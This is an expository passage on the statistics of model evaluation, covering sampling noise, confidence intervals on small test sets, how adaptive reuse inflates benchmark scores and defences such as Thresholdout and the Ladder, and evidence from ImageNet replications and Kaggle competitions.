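Language models also add noise to scores because they choose their words partly at random. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two-thirds of the variance in a score then comes from the model's randomness and one-third from the choice of questions. Having the model answer every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and four times cuts it by half, but repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions also cuts the variance by half, and it requires half as many answers as asking each question four times. Repeats are therefore worth paying for mainly when questions cost more than answers.

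Randomness in a model's answers also increases the disagreement between two checkpoints. In Miller's example, a checkpoint that answered the whole set twice would disagree with itself on a third of the questions, and its two scores on 100 questions would typically differ by several points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, to avoid the problem. Lowering it changes the model under test and may not reduce the total variance, since a model that was right half the time on a question may become always right or always wrong.

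Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't remove differences between training runs or between neighboring checkpoints. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on a science test, ARC Challenge, varied by 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of training for models with a billion weights. They divided the spread of scores among different models by this kind of noise. The ratio predicted fairly well whether a benchmark's ranking of small models would hold for larger ones, but neither measure was much use alone. Some subsets with fewer than half of a benchmark's questions had a higher ratio than the full benchmark and led to better decisions. But choosing such a subset also relies on finite data, so the subset should be checked on models that weren't used to choose it.

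### Error bars on small sets

The usual 95% interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller recommended this interval for evaluations in general, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, objected that it fails on the small, specialized test sets that developers increasingly use.

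The usual interval fails most clearly when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. A filter with a true miss rate of 2% has about a 13% chance of catching all of 100 harmful test cases. If it does, the estimated standard error of its miss rate is √(0 × 1/100) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% and excludes the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with true scores between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals, which rely on a normal approximation, contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95% on small sets. The 92.5% figure is an average over all true scores, including many near 0 and 1, where the normal approximation is worst, so the shortfall is probably smaller for a developer whose models score around 70%.

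Better intervals are easy to calculate. The Wilson interval contains every true score that would make the observed result unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from that true score instead of the measured one. For example, Verma's checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions has a Wilson interval of roughly 50% to 80%, which includes the 55.6% it later scored on 500. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and contains the true score at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all true scores as equally likely. For grouped questions and paired comparisons on small sets, they found that only Bayesian methods gave reliable intervals.

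None of these intervals corrects for selection. If Verma's checkpoint was picked as the best of several on those 36 questions, its interval is centered too high.

### Dividing scarce data

A developer who trains a model from scratch has to decide how many labeled examples to hold back for validation. Kearns (1996), in *A Bound on the Error of Cross Validation*, bounded the true error of the chosen model. One part of the bound shrinks as the training set grows, so holding back more examples increases it. The other part, the error from choosing on a finite validation set, grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of validation examples.

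Kearns then ran an experiment with 5,000 artificial examples. Each was a point on a line that he had cut into 10, 100 or 500 equal segments with alternating labels, and he flipped 30% of the labels at random. He used the validation set to choose how many segments the model should use. Holding back about 10% of the examples for validation was nearly optimal in all three cases. With 10 segments, anything from 10% to 50% did about as well, but with 100 segments, holding back half was clearly worse.

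Holding out 10% of the data leaves 500 examples for comparing models when the full set has 5,000, but only 10 when it has 100, so the same percentage doesn't suit both. According to *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025), the held-out part needs to be large enough for the gap between two models to exceed the error in measuring it. That gap may narrow as both models improve with more training data.

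A developer choosing among finished checkpoints or prompts does not need to reserve examples for training, but still has to divide them between choosing a candidate and measuring its performance. The table shows this trade-off for 1,000 questions and ten checkpoints whose true scores average 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, assuming independent errors.

| Questions for choosing | Questions for measuring | Expected true score of the winner | 95% margin on its untouched score |
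|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 74.2% | no untouched score |
| 900 | 100 | 74.1% | ±8.6 points |
| 500 | 500 | 73.8% | ±3.9 points |
| 100 | 900 | 72.5% | ±2.9 points |

An even split lowers accuracy for users by 0.4 points and gives the developer an unbiased score with a tolerable margin of error. With only 100 questions, it lowers the winner's expected true score from 72.5% to 71.9%. The score on the untouched half is still unbiased, but its margin of 12.5 points either way makes it of little practical use.

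Cross-validation avoids setting aside a fixed validation set, but its estimates are still imprecise when the sample is small. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) examined this in brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers to recognize a disease or a mental state from scans. The median sample size across 642 studies was 89. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 75%, even 100 independent test examples would give an error range of about 7 percentage points either way (covering 90% of cases). On real brain scans, the error range of cross-validation was at least 10 points either way.

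Researchers can also easily underestimate the error. Many calculate it from the spread of scores across folds, but these scores aren't independent because the folds share training data. In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars calculated this way were at best about 70% as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulations to measure how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, and also found that error bars were often too narrow.

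Varoquaux showed that trying many analyses and reporting only the best can produce a strong result from this noise alone. He took scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that no classifier should have done better than 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard versions of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, their scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With 6 sessions, the best score was 57%, and with only 4 it was 71%.

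### Ten runs of one task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has published results based on far fewer examples than any of the numbers recommended above. In April 2026, it reported that a checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, had completed an attack on a simulated computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in 6 of 10.

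The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. The exact 95% intervals for their completion rates are 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, respectively. Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value from all the ways that 9 successes could fall among 20 attempts. If both checkpoints had the same completion rate, a difference at least this large would arise about 37% of the time (p = 0.37), so the test gives little evidence of improvement. With 3 successes for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 to reach the 5% level.

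The two checkpoints may still differ in capability. The Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, which starts from no preference for either checkpoint, gives about a 90% chance that the newer one has the higher completion rate on this task. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, each checkpoint would need roughly 40 attempts for an 80% chance of confirming the difference.

The ten attempts show that both checkpoints can complete this attack at least some of the time. That is enough for some safety decisions, since an attacker who can retry may need only one success. But the attempts give little information about how often the model would succeed against other networks. Under Miller's assumption that success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ten attempts at one task give only about as much information as single attempts at two or three different tasks, and even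 unlimited attempts would give no more than single attempts at three. The results also don't show how much success rates vary between networks. Qiu points out that a test with a single source can't measure this, so an evaluator has to estimate it from other tasks.

METR, a research organization that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has the same problem with its longest tasks. Its suite has 228 tasks, but only 5 would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If a model completed 4 of those 5, the exact 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks would run from 28% to 99%. Two models would differ at the 5% level on these tasks alone only if one completed at least 4 more than the other. Repeating the five tasks would measure each model's success rate on them more precisely, but estimating its success rate on long tasks in general would require more long tasks.

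## How often can one test set be reused?

So far we have assumed that the developer fixes the list of candidates before seeing any results. In practice, a developer scores a few prompts, then writes the next ones based on which did well. Adaptive data analysis is the study of how this affects measured scores.

### Why the earlier bounds stop working

The theory covers any average, not only accuracy. A statistical query is a function that gives each example a number between 0 and 1, and the goal is to estimate its average over the whole population that examples are drawn from. If the function gives 1 to every question a model answers correctly and 0 to the rest, its average is the model's true accuracy.

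An adaptive analyst can choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, write this as a rule A:

f_t = A(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

Here f_t is the candidate in round t and R_t is its reported score. The rule can be anything, including a developer's intuition.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a candidate that doesn't depend on the test questions. But the prompt a developer writes in round ten depends on the previous nine scores, which depend on the questions. This happens even when the questions and answers are hidden, because each score gives the developer a little information about the answers.

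The developer can still get a bound by counting every candidate they might have tested. Suppose they always react to the same scores in the same way, and the evaluator rounds each score to a whole percentage point. Then there is one possible candidate in round one, up to 101 in round two (one for each possible score), and up to 101² in round three. All of these candidates are fixed before anyone sees a result, so the bound for a fixed list applies to all of them.

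After 100 rounds, though, the tree has about 101^99 candidates. Measuring all of them to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 92,000 questions, compared with 1,660 for 100 candidates fixed in advance. The number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates in the tree, and that logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of rounds. Reusing one set of 92,000 questions takes only about 45% fewer questions than giving each of the 100 candidates its own fresh set of 1,660, for a total of 166,000.

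### The majority-vote attack

The bound could simply be too pessimistic. Blum and Hardt showed with an attack that scores on a reused set can really go this wrong. In the simplest version, the correct answer to each of n yes-or-no questions is a coin flip, so every possible model has a true score of 50%. The attacker never looks at the questions and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit k lists of random answers and note the score of each.
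2. If a list scores below 50%, flip all its answers, so that it scores above 50%.
3. On each question, give the answer that most of the k lists now give, and submit the result.

Blum and Hardt's attacker discards the lists that score below 50%. Flipping them instead makes the attack stronger, because all k lists then contribute to the vote.

The final score is easy to approximate. The score of a random list has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n around 50%. After flipping, every list is on the lucky side, and the average distance of a normal variable from its mean is 0.8 standard deviations. Each list is therefore right on any given test question with probability

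1/2 + 0.4/√n

On 1,000 questions this is 51.3%, which is a tiny advantage. But the lists are independent of one another, so voting adds up the advantages. Count each correct vote as +1 and each wrong vote as −1. The total over k lists has a mean of 0.8k/√n and a standard deviation of about √k. The majority is right when the total is positive, which happens with probability

Φ(0.8k/√n ÷ √k) = Φ(0.8√(k/n))

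where Φ is again the chance that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. For n = 1,000 and k = 400, the vote scores about 69% on the test set. On new questions it would get 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing except which way the coins fell in this set. If the attacker discards the losing lists, only about 200 vote, and the score is about 64%.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list on 1,000 questions | Majority vote on the same questions | True score of either |
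|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 56% | 94% | 50% |

The second column shows the ordinary winner's curse. The first k lists don't depend on any results, so the bound for a fixed list covers them, and none of their scores is likely to be off by much more than 5 points. Only the last submission is adaptive, and that one step is enough to inflate the score by 19 points.

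In an even simpler attack, the attacker changes one answer at a time and checks whether the score rises or falls. This reveals all 1,000 labels in 1,001 submissions, but it requires exact scores, so rounding to a whole percentage point defeats it. Rounding does little against the majority-vote attack. Blum and Hardt report that it still works when scores are off by as much as 1/√n, or 3.2 percentage points here. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places at the time. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 12,000 coin-flip labels, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. The majority-vote attack strongly inflated the final submission's score on those 4,000, while its score on the other 8,000 stayed close to 50%.

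A developer could make the same mistake without meaning to. For example, they might test 20 small prompt changes separately on 1,000 questions, keep the ones that raise the score and combine them. If none of the changes has any true effect and each alters the result on 2% of the questions, about ten will raise the score, by an average of 0.36 points each. If their effects add up, the combined prompt gains about 3.6 points on the test set and nothing on new questions. If the developer adopted only the best change, the false gain would be about 0.8 points.

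### The square-root limit

When the evaluator reports every score accurately, keeping the inflation from the majority vote below 5 points takes about 40 questions per submission, or 16,000 for 400 submissions. An evaluator who withholds some scores or reports them less precisely can use fewer questions. Hardt and Ullman's *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (2014) and Steinke and Ullman's *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) show that there is a limit to how much this can reduce the number.

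Dwork and colleagues summarize the result as showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can use n examples to accurately answer more than about n² adaptive queries from an adversary who knows the true distribution. The test set must therefore grow roughly as √k to answer k adaptive queries. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 requires a test set ten times as large, compared with one about 50% larger if the queries are all chosen in advance.

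The proofs use fingerprinting codes, which were originally designed to trace a pirated copy back to the buyers who made it. The analyst asks queries built like these codes, so that any accurate set of answers reveals which examples are in the test set. The analyst can then ask a query whose average on those examples is far from its true average.

Unlike an ordinary developer, this analyst already knows the true distribution and could calculate every true score without a test set. The limit rules out a guarantee that covers every analyst, but it doesn't predict what will happen in a given project. It also doesn't apply to slow algorithms, which can answer exponentially many adaptive queries. Their accuracy depends on how many different examples could exist, and nobody knows how to run them in a reasonable time on realistic problems.

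The error also depends on the number of rounds. Blum and Hardt cite an earlier algorithm whose error grows as √(r log k / n) when the analyst adapts at most r times, however many queries they ask in each round. The simplest way to get a similar guarantee is to use a separate part of the test set for each round. For example, suppose a developer tests 500 candidates in five batches and looks at the results only between batches. To measure every candidate to within 5 points with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 1,980 questions per batch, or 9,900 in all. The majority-vote attack has only two rounds, so an evaluator who scored the final vote on a second set would expose it.

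### Why noise helps

Adding random noise to a test set's scores can allow the set to be reused more often, even though it makes each score less accurate. The reason comes from differential privacy, a definition that computer scientists developed to protect individuals in a database. An algorithm is differentially private if replacing any one example in its data hardly changes the probability of any output. In the strict version, the probability changes by at most a factor of exp(λ), where λ is a small number called the privacy loss.

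A candidate that overfits a test set does better on the questions in the set than on other questions from the same source. For that to happen, the choice of candidate must depend on which questions are in the set, and differential privacy limits this dependence. Imagine replacing one test question with a fresh one. The final candidate would come out almost the same way, so its chance of answering the original question correctly is at most exp(λ) times what it would be after the replacement. But after the replacement, the original question is simply a new question from the same source, and the candidate's chance of answering it is its true score. Averaging over all the test questions gives

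expected score on the test set ≤ exp(λ) × expected true score

With λ = 0.05 and an expected true score of 70%, the expected score on the test set is at most 73.6%.

Dwork and colleagues rely on two further properties. First, anything calculated from private answers is also private, provided the calculation doesn't use the data again. The guarantee therefore covers whatever the developer does with the scores, and nobody has to model the developer's reasoning. Second, privacy losses add up predictably, even when later queries depend on earlier answers.

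The second property explains how a square root can arise. Replacing one of n questions changes a score by at most 1/n. If the evaluator adds noise of scale σ from a Laplace distribution (a symmetric distribution with a sharp peak), the privacy loss per score is 1/(σn). Over k scores, the total loss grows roughly as √k/(σn) when the individual losses are small and the evaluator accepts a tiny probability that the guarantee fails. To keep both the noise and the total loss constant, n has to grow as √k. Adding noise therefore reduces the number of questions needed for a fixed accuracy from about k to about √k. The hardness results show that this is close to the best possible.

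Noise has a similar effect on the majority vote. With 1,000 questions, the scores of random lists vary by only 1.6 points. If the evaluator adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to every score, the attacker often flips the wrong lists, and the final vote after 400 submissions scores about 56% instead of 69%. The attacker can still reach 69%, but needs about 11 times as many submissions. The drawback is that an honest developer also receives scores that are typically off by several points.

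### Thresholdout

Noisy scores are a high price for developers who aren't overfitting. Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that uses up its protection only when a result on the training set fails to hold on the test set. The evaluator chooses a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget B, and draws all the noise from Laplace distributions:

1. Add noise of scale 2σ to T.
2. For each query, calculate its average on the training set and on the test set.
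3. If the two averages differ by no more than the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale 4σ, report the training average.
4. If they differ by more, report the test average plus noise of scale σ, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget reaches zero, stop answering.

In step 3, the developer learns only that the two averages are close. The developer already had the training average, so this gives them almost no information about the test set. This is why the number of queries can be exponentially large in n, as long as few of them overfit the training set.

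Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin flip. An analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign and was large enough on both sets, then classified examples by a vote of the 500 strongest. A careful person might do something similar, since this procedure checks every attribute on held-out data. But the vote scored over 63% on both sets, when no classifier could truly do better than 50%.

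The figure follows from the calculation used for the majority vote. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck. Their correlations on the test set average about 1.5/√n, compared with 0.8/√n for the random lists, because the analyst dropped the weakly correlated ones. The expected score is then Φ(1.5 × √(500/10,000)), or 63%.

When the analyst got all test results through Thresholdout, with T set to 4 points, the classifier no longer overfitted the test set. The reported accuracy could still be up to 4 points too high, because Thresholdout reports the training average whenever it is within 4 points of the test average. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection with the label. A classifier using exactly those 20 would be right only about 61% of the time, but the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

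These settings were looser than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the values in the proof aren't meant for direct use. For 1,000 queries, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of 10, their formula requires about 69 million test examples, while giving each query its own fresh test set would take about 2.1 million. The theorem shows how the number of examples required grows, but for any realistic number of examples, the evidence that Thresholdout works comes from experiments like the one above.

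Thresholdout also assumes that the training average is a sensible first guess. A large model may have memorized much of its training data, in which case the two averages would differ on almost every query and the budget would soon run out. The theorem allows any other source for the first guess, so the developer could use a separate validation set instead. Thresholdout also requires someone other than the developer, or at least a program the developer can't bypass, to hold the test set and answer the queries.

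### The Ladder

In a competition or on a public benchmark, people mainly want to know the best score so far. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the Ladder, reports only that. The evaluator chooses a step size η, such as 1 percentage point, and starts with a published record of zero:

1. Score each new submission on the test set.
2. If its score beats the published record by more than η, round the score to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new record.
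3. Otherwise, publish the old record again.

A submission that doesn't beat the record by the minimum step gets no score of its own, so the submitter can't tell whether it was slightly better than the record or far worse. This removes most of the information used in the majority vote. Even with no minimum step, only six or seven of 400 random lists would set a new record, on average.

The error bound comes from the same counting argument as before. When the evaluator publishes every score, the tree of possible candidates branches 101 ways in each round. With the Ladder it branches only when the record changes, and the record can rise by η only about 1/η times before it reaches 100%. To describe everything that happened in k rounds, one only has to list the rounds with a new record and the new values. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to this much smaller tree gives Blum and Hardt's bound. The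 probability that the published record differs from the best true score so far by more than ε + η is at most

exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

The bound is useful only when ε²n exceeds roughly (1/η) ln k. Setting ε equal to η then gives an error that shrinks as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The table shows how many questions are needed to guarantee an error of at most about 5 points with 95% confidence. The last column uses a step of 1.7 points, which makes the Ladder's requirement about as small as the bound allows.

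| Submissions | Candidates fixed in advance | Adaptive, every score published to the nearest point | Adaptive, Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,660 | 92,000 | 283,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,120 | 923,000 | 347,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,580 | 9.2 million | 412,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,500 | 923 million | 540,000 |

The test set size that the Ladder requires hardly grows with the number of submissions, but it is very large even for a few. Under these bounds, publishing every score requires a smaller test set when there are fewer than about 340 submissions. The bounds are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error is probably much smaller in most competitions.

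Halving the error also takes about eight times as many questions with the Ladder, compared with four times for a fixed list. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced this to a little under six times with a randomized version. He also showed that any further improvement would lead to progress on the general problem of adaptive queries, where researchers had been stuck for years. He pointed out that the same approach applies to hyperparameter tuning and to deciding when to stop training, since both only require knowing the best result so far.

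Few organizers would know which step size to choose, so Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that sets it automatically. A submission must beat the current best by at least one standard error of the paired difference between their scores. This version has no proof, but it held up in their simulated attack. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, where the public ranking used 3,600 examples. Only a few of the top ten changed places, and the differences weren't statistically significant. The teams had hardly overfitted, so this test shows that the Ladder does little harm in such a competition, but not that it would help in one where teams had overfitted badly.

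The guarantee assumes that the submitter has no other source of scores, but someone with several accounts could start a new record on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of questions needed to keep the error within ε grows roughly as M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts. Participants also get no feedback on small improvements, even real ones. With a step of 1.7 points, a team that improves its model by 1 point would see no change.

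Blum and Hardt noticed that their algorithm, the Ladder, could explain why heavily reused test sets sometimes cause little trouble. If every researcher checks only whether a new model is clearly better than the previous best, they collectively behave as if they were using the Ladder.

### Many notions of best

That explanation holds only if there is a single ranking. Developers of language models usually look at separate scores for areas such as mathematics, coding and safety, and users disagree about which matter most. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked what happens to the Ladder's guarantee in this case. In their setting, a benchmark has d criteria, and in each round someone chooses how to weight them. The evaluator reports only the best weighted score so far.

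For a fixed error and confidence level, the required test set size still grows only as log k when the number of criteria is fixed. Once the number of criteria is on the order of log k, the required size grows as √k, the same as for arbitrary adaptive queries. Between these two cases, the extra test data needed because of adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

A small example shows why extra criteria matter. Three models arrive one after another:

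| Model | Accuracy | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 50% |

If only accuracy counts, the first model sets the record and the other two reveal nothing. If users may choose how to weight the criteria, the second model is best on average and the third is best on safety, so each submission sets a new record under some weighting. The number of models that can each set a record this way by a clear margin grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

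Allouah and Duchi turn this into a proof. They take a long sequence of such models, each certain to lead under its own weighting, and shift each model's scores slightly by an amount that depends on the answer to a statistical query. The model leads whatever the answer is, so the reported record reveals the answer. A leaderboard that could track all these records accurately could answer any sequence of adaptive queries, so the √k limit applies to it. The limit applies even if the evaluator names only the leading model and reports no scores. If users can rank models by only one criterion at a time, the requirement reaches √k only when the number of criteria is on the order of k.

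The number of criteria needed is modest in principle, because log k only doubles when the number of submissions goes from 1,000 to a million. But the theorem leaves the constants unspecified, so an organizer can't use it to judge whether five or ten criteria are already too many. To test this, Allouah and Duchi attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each.

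Their attacker picks two existing models and builds thousands of routers, programs that send each prompt to one of the two at random. Apart from luck, every router performs about as well as the average of the two models. The attacker submits them all, keeps those that look promising from the feedback, and combines them by majority vote into one final router. With scalar feedback, the evaluator publishes an overall score only when it sets a new record, as in the Ladder but without a minimum step. With Pareto feedback, the evaluator publishes a router's score on every task, unless some earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one.

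Allouah and Duchi randomly split the questions into a reused set and a held-out set 250 times. They counted a false winner whenever the final router beat all the original models on the reused set but not on the held-out set. The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused examples | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
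|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out set, so every apparent win was false. The difference between the two kinds of feedback is clearest on HELM Lite, where the evaluator published task scores for almost 13,000 routers per trial under Pareto feedback. Under scalar feedback it almost never published a new record, so the attacker had nothing to combine.

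Scalar feedback was far from safe on the other three benchmarks. On LiveBench, the attacker produced a false winner in three-quarters of trials, even though it saw only about two new records per trial. The ordinary winner's curse probably contributed more to this than the majority vote did, since 2,048 submissions were scored on the same 204 questions.

Requiring a minimum improvement before publishing anything helped with both kinds of feedback. On HELM Capabilities, a margin of half a point reduced the false-winner rate to 66.8% with Pareto feedback and 8.4% with scalar feedback. Larger margins reduced it further but also hid real improvements, and beyond some point the published records became less accurate.

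Allouah and Duchi stress that their attacks establish a vulnerability but leave open how often it affects ordinary model development. Few developers would submit 32,768 random routers, and developers usually have some reason for changing a model besides the last set of scores. Replications of public benchmarks have also been fairly reassuring, but Allouah and Duchi argue that experience with a single overall score may not apply to benchmarks where developers track many separate scores. To find out, researchers would have to trace which task scores influenced later models and check whether those models' gains persist on fresh examples.

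## Have well-known public benchmarks been overfitted?

By 2018, researchers had been testing image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny photos in ten categories, and ImageNet of larger photos in 1,000 categories. Many researchers tuned hyperparameters directly on the images they used to report accuracy. If heavy reuse caused overfitting close to the worst case that theory allows, these two benchmarks were an obvious place to look for it.

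### New images for old tests

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested for overfitting by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new images from the original sources (a larger image collection for CIFAR-10 and the photo site Flickr for ImageNet) and followed the original procedure for selecting and labeling them. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They ran a wide range of published models on the old and new images, and every model was less accurate on the new ones, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

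| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Older network (VGG) | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, a method from before such networks | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet | Best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet | Early network (AlexNet) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |
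| ImageNet | Fisher vectors, a method from before such networks | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points |

Sampling error on the new sets is only about 1 or 2 points, too small to explain drops this large. The old scores may have been inflated, or the new images may have been harder. To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared older models with newer ones. Researchers developed the newer models after more years of testing on the old images, so adaptive reuse should have inflated those models' scores the most. Suppose an early model scored 80% and a later one 90%, but 5 points of the later score came from tuning to the test images. On new images of the same difficulty, the early model would still score 80% but the later one only 85%, so the gain would shrink from 10 points to 5.

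Recht and colleagues found no such pattern. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The order of the models also hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell to third place and the fourth-best rose to first, while AlexNet stayed 64th.

The figure of 1.7 partly reflects the percentage scale, because a model with 98% accuracy has few errors to add. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model in which each classifier has a skill s and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The classifier's accuracy is then

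Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Harder images raise μ, which lowers the value in the outer parentheses by the same amount for every classifier. For the three CIFAR-10 models in the table, that value falls by 0.45, 0.44 and 0.45, as it would if the new images were simply harder. For the three ImageNet models, it falls by 0.36, 0.31 and 0.32. The best network's slightly larger fall corresponds to about 1.5 points of accuracy. A small adaptive effect could explain this difference, but so could a change in the spread of difficulty.

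Recht and colleagues say their data can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would also preserve the order. But on ImageNet this would be a strange coincidence, because Fisher vectors lost about as many points as the best neural network, even though researchers had spent years refining neural networks on those images.

Harder images are a more natural explanation, and Recht and colleagues showed how easily a test set's difficulty can change. They asked online workers which candidate photos showed the labeled object, and recorded the share of workers who selected each photo. They built their main ImageNet test set to match the original on this measure. Average accuracy was 12 points lower on this set than on the original, but 2 points higher on another set made of the photos that workers selected most often. Both sets came from the same pool of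 candidates, and they had removed incorrectly labeled photos from both.

### Selection bias in the new test set

Recht and colleagues thought their new images matched the difficulty of the original ImageNet images, because workers had selected 71% of the old images and 73% of the new ones on average. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that the match was flawed because of a form of the winner's curse in the selection of images rather than models.

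Recht and colleagues estimated each photo's selection rate from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The original ImageNet team had already selected photos that most workers accepted, but the new candidates included many unclear ones. A new candidate with a high measured rate was therefore more likely to have that rate by luck than an original image with the same rate. In a simplified calculation by Engstrom and colleagues, a set matched with ten workers per photo looks like a mixture in which 71% of the photos are as clear as the originals and 29% come from the unfiltered pool. The bias shrinks as more workers judge each photo, but never disappears completely.

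Engstrom and colleagues then showed every new image, and some of the originals, to 40 workers. This time the average rate was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both rates were higher than before, partly because they had screened the workers more carefully, but the new images now appeared less clear than the originals. The original data also supported this result, since the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14 when they repeated the matching with five workers per photo instead of ten.

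After correcting for the difference in clarity, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the average 11.7-point drop on ImageNet remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting or other differences between the sets could account for those points, and the data aren't enough to separate the two. Unless the new images were easier in some other respect, adaptive overfitting therefore inflated ImageNet accuracy by at most about 5 points on average, and the effect may have been close to zero.

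### What happened in 120 competitions

Kaggle competitions randomly split one test set into a public part and a private part, which avoids the difficulty of matching new images to old ones. Participants submit predictions for the whole test set, but until the deadline they see only their score on the public part. The final ranking depends on the private part. If participants overfit the public part, their public scores should exceed their private ones.

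*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. It looked most closely at the 34 that used accuracy as the score. In all but one of these, public and private accuracy rose together and stayed close to equal. In most, the average difference was within 2 points, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one.

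Among the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be strongest, Roelofs and colleagues found larger differences between public and private scores. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, the best submissions scored about 1 point higher on the public part than on the private part. That is more than the ordinary winner's curse would produce. With almost 60,000 public examples, the sampling error was about 0.2 points. If all 24,532 submissions were equally good and independent, the best public score would be inflated by only about 0.8 points on average. Participants may have adapted slightly to the public examples, or the split may not have been perfectly random. In a speech recognition competition, however, the best submissions did better on the private part.

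Five of the 34 competitions had much larger average differences. Roelofs and colleagues went through the data descriptions and forums to find out why:

| Competition | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|
| Recognizing what kind of floor a robot is on | The organizers didn't split the measurements randomly |
| Decoding brain activity | Recordings from only seven people, with each person's data in only one part |
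| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 400 public and 100 private examples |
| A machine-learning course in Korea | 209 public and 209 private examples |
| Telling images with text from images without | 90 public and 210 private examples |

Roelofs and colleagues set these cases aside as outliers and suggested a minimum of 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting. Excluding them makes sense for a study of ordinary competitions, but three of the five had test sets about as large as those in many safety evaluations. Still, their gaps aren't clear evidence of adaptive overfitting. With 209 examples in each part and an accuracy of 80%, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 3.9 points. All submissions were scored on the same split, so similar models would gain or lose together. In these competitions the gap was also smaller among the very best submissions,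 where overfitting should make it larger.

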